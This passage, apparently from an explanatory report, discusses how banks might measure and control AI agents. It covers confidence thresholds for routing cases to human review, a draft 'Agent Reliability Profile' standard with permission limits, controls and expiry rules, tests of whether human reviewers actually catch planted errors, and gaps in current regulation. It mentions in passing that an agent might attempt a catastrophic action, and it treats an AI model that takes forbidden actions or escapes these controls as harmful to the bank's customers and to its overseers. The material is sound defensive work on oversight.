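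The amount of review at a single target is also a noisy way to compare systems, because many models use only a few confidence levels and a small change in the threshold can move a large group of cases. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate in development, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, but Qwen needed nearly twice as much review (61.9% against 33.9%) because its nearest available threshold overshot the target by a wide margin. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

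The agents in this test only had to write a verdict, so it did not measure how well agents carry out actions. The method would work for actions if the company defined success as the right entry in the payment processor's records. The company would also need to check that reviewers' corrections were carried out, because the software can fail to send a refund that a person has correctly approved.

### Profiles that expire

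The result of such a test applies only to the version of the system tested. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard document that would make this explicit. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

In a Profile, a bank describes how much an agent does without a person, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. In one of the draft's examples, a coding agent for internal software may read code, run tests and propose changes, but only a person can add those changes to the main version. The bank would also list minimum results that the agent must meet however good its average is, such as no attempt at a catastrophic action.

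The evidence behind a Profile can have three levels. At the lowest, the bank compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings without running any tests. At the middle level, the bank tests the agent, and at the highest, an independent assessor does. If the evidence for the agent's controls is at the lowest level, so is the overall rating, however good the rest of the evidence is. This rule is sensible because untested controls leave the risk unknown, even if the agent is otherwise well tested.

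A Profile covers one combination of model, harness, tools, permissions and surroundings. The bank lists in advance the changes that would void it, such as a new model version or the removal of an important control. In one example, a supplier releases a new model for an agent that handles payment problems, and the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent. In both of the draft's detailed examples, the Profile expires after a month. That leaves little time to collect enough trials to support a claim of high reliability, so banks would have to do much of the testing before they deploy each version.

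Hsu and colleagues also want banks to test whether people actually review the actions they approve. If a bank finds from its records that people approve everything without thinking, it should classify the agent as one that works without approval for each action, whatever its settings are. The bank can test reviewers by mixing harmless but incorrect proposals with real ones, blocking the incorrect ones before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. A similar test could provide a measured figure to replace the 90% that Chatrath and colleagues had to assume.

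Hsu and colleagues define reliability as assurance that an agent will stay within its intended limits. This leaves an important gap in their proposal, because an agent could stay within those limits all the time and still never send half the refunds it decides on. They do recommend reporting task success and recovery from errors, but neither of their detailed examples includes a minimum rate for completing permitted actions. A bank could easily add one, such as carrying out at least 99% of approved payments exactly as approved.

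Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on one internal platform. They suggest giving such a platform its own Profile, which the Profiles of its agents would depend on. This would save a lot of repeated testing, but a fault in the platform could void every agent's Profile at once. Hsu and colleagues have not yet tried the system on real deployments, so nobody knows how well it would work.

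### What standards and regulators ask for

According to Hsu and colleagues, none of the main frameworks measures how reliably a particular agent works after a company deploys it. In April 2026, the US banking agencies issued guidance on model risk (SR 26-2) that excludes generative and agentic AI, so banks have to rely on their general risk management for these systems. The risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, gives organisations a structure for managing AI risk but sets no metric or threshold.

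The European Union's AI Act classifies uses of AI by risk and imposes duties for high-risk systems, including logging, human oversight and robustness. Hsu and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't measure how reliably a deployed agent operates or define levels of autonomy. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, allows an outside body to certify that a company manages AI properly, but the certificate covers the company's management system and not the behaviour of any one agent. Hsu and colleagues have an interest in finding such gaps, since they designed the Profile to fill them, but they describe the gaps specifically enough for others to check.

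In July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator and several industry partners published a model for checking an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action goes ahead, with a log that reveals tampering. These checks can stop an agent from doing something it has no permission to do. A bank would still have to compare the log with the payment records to find out whether a permitted payment went through as the agent intended.
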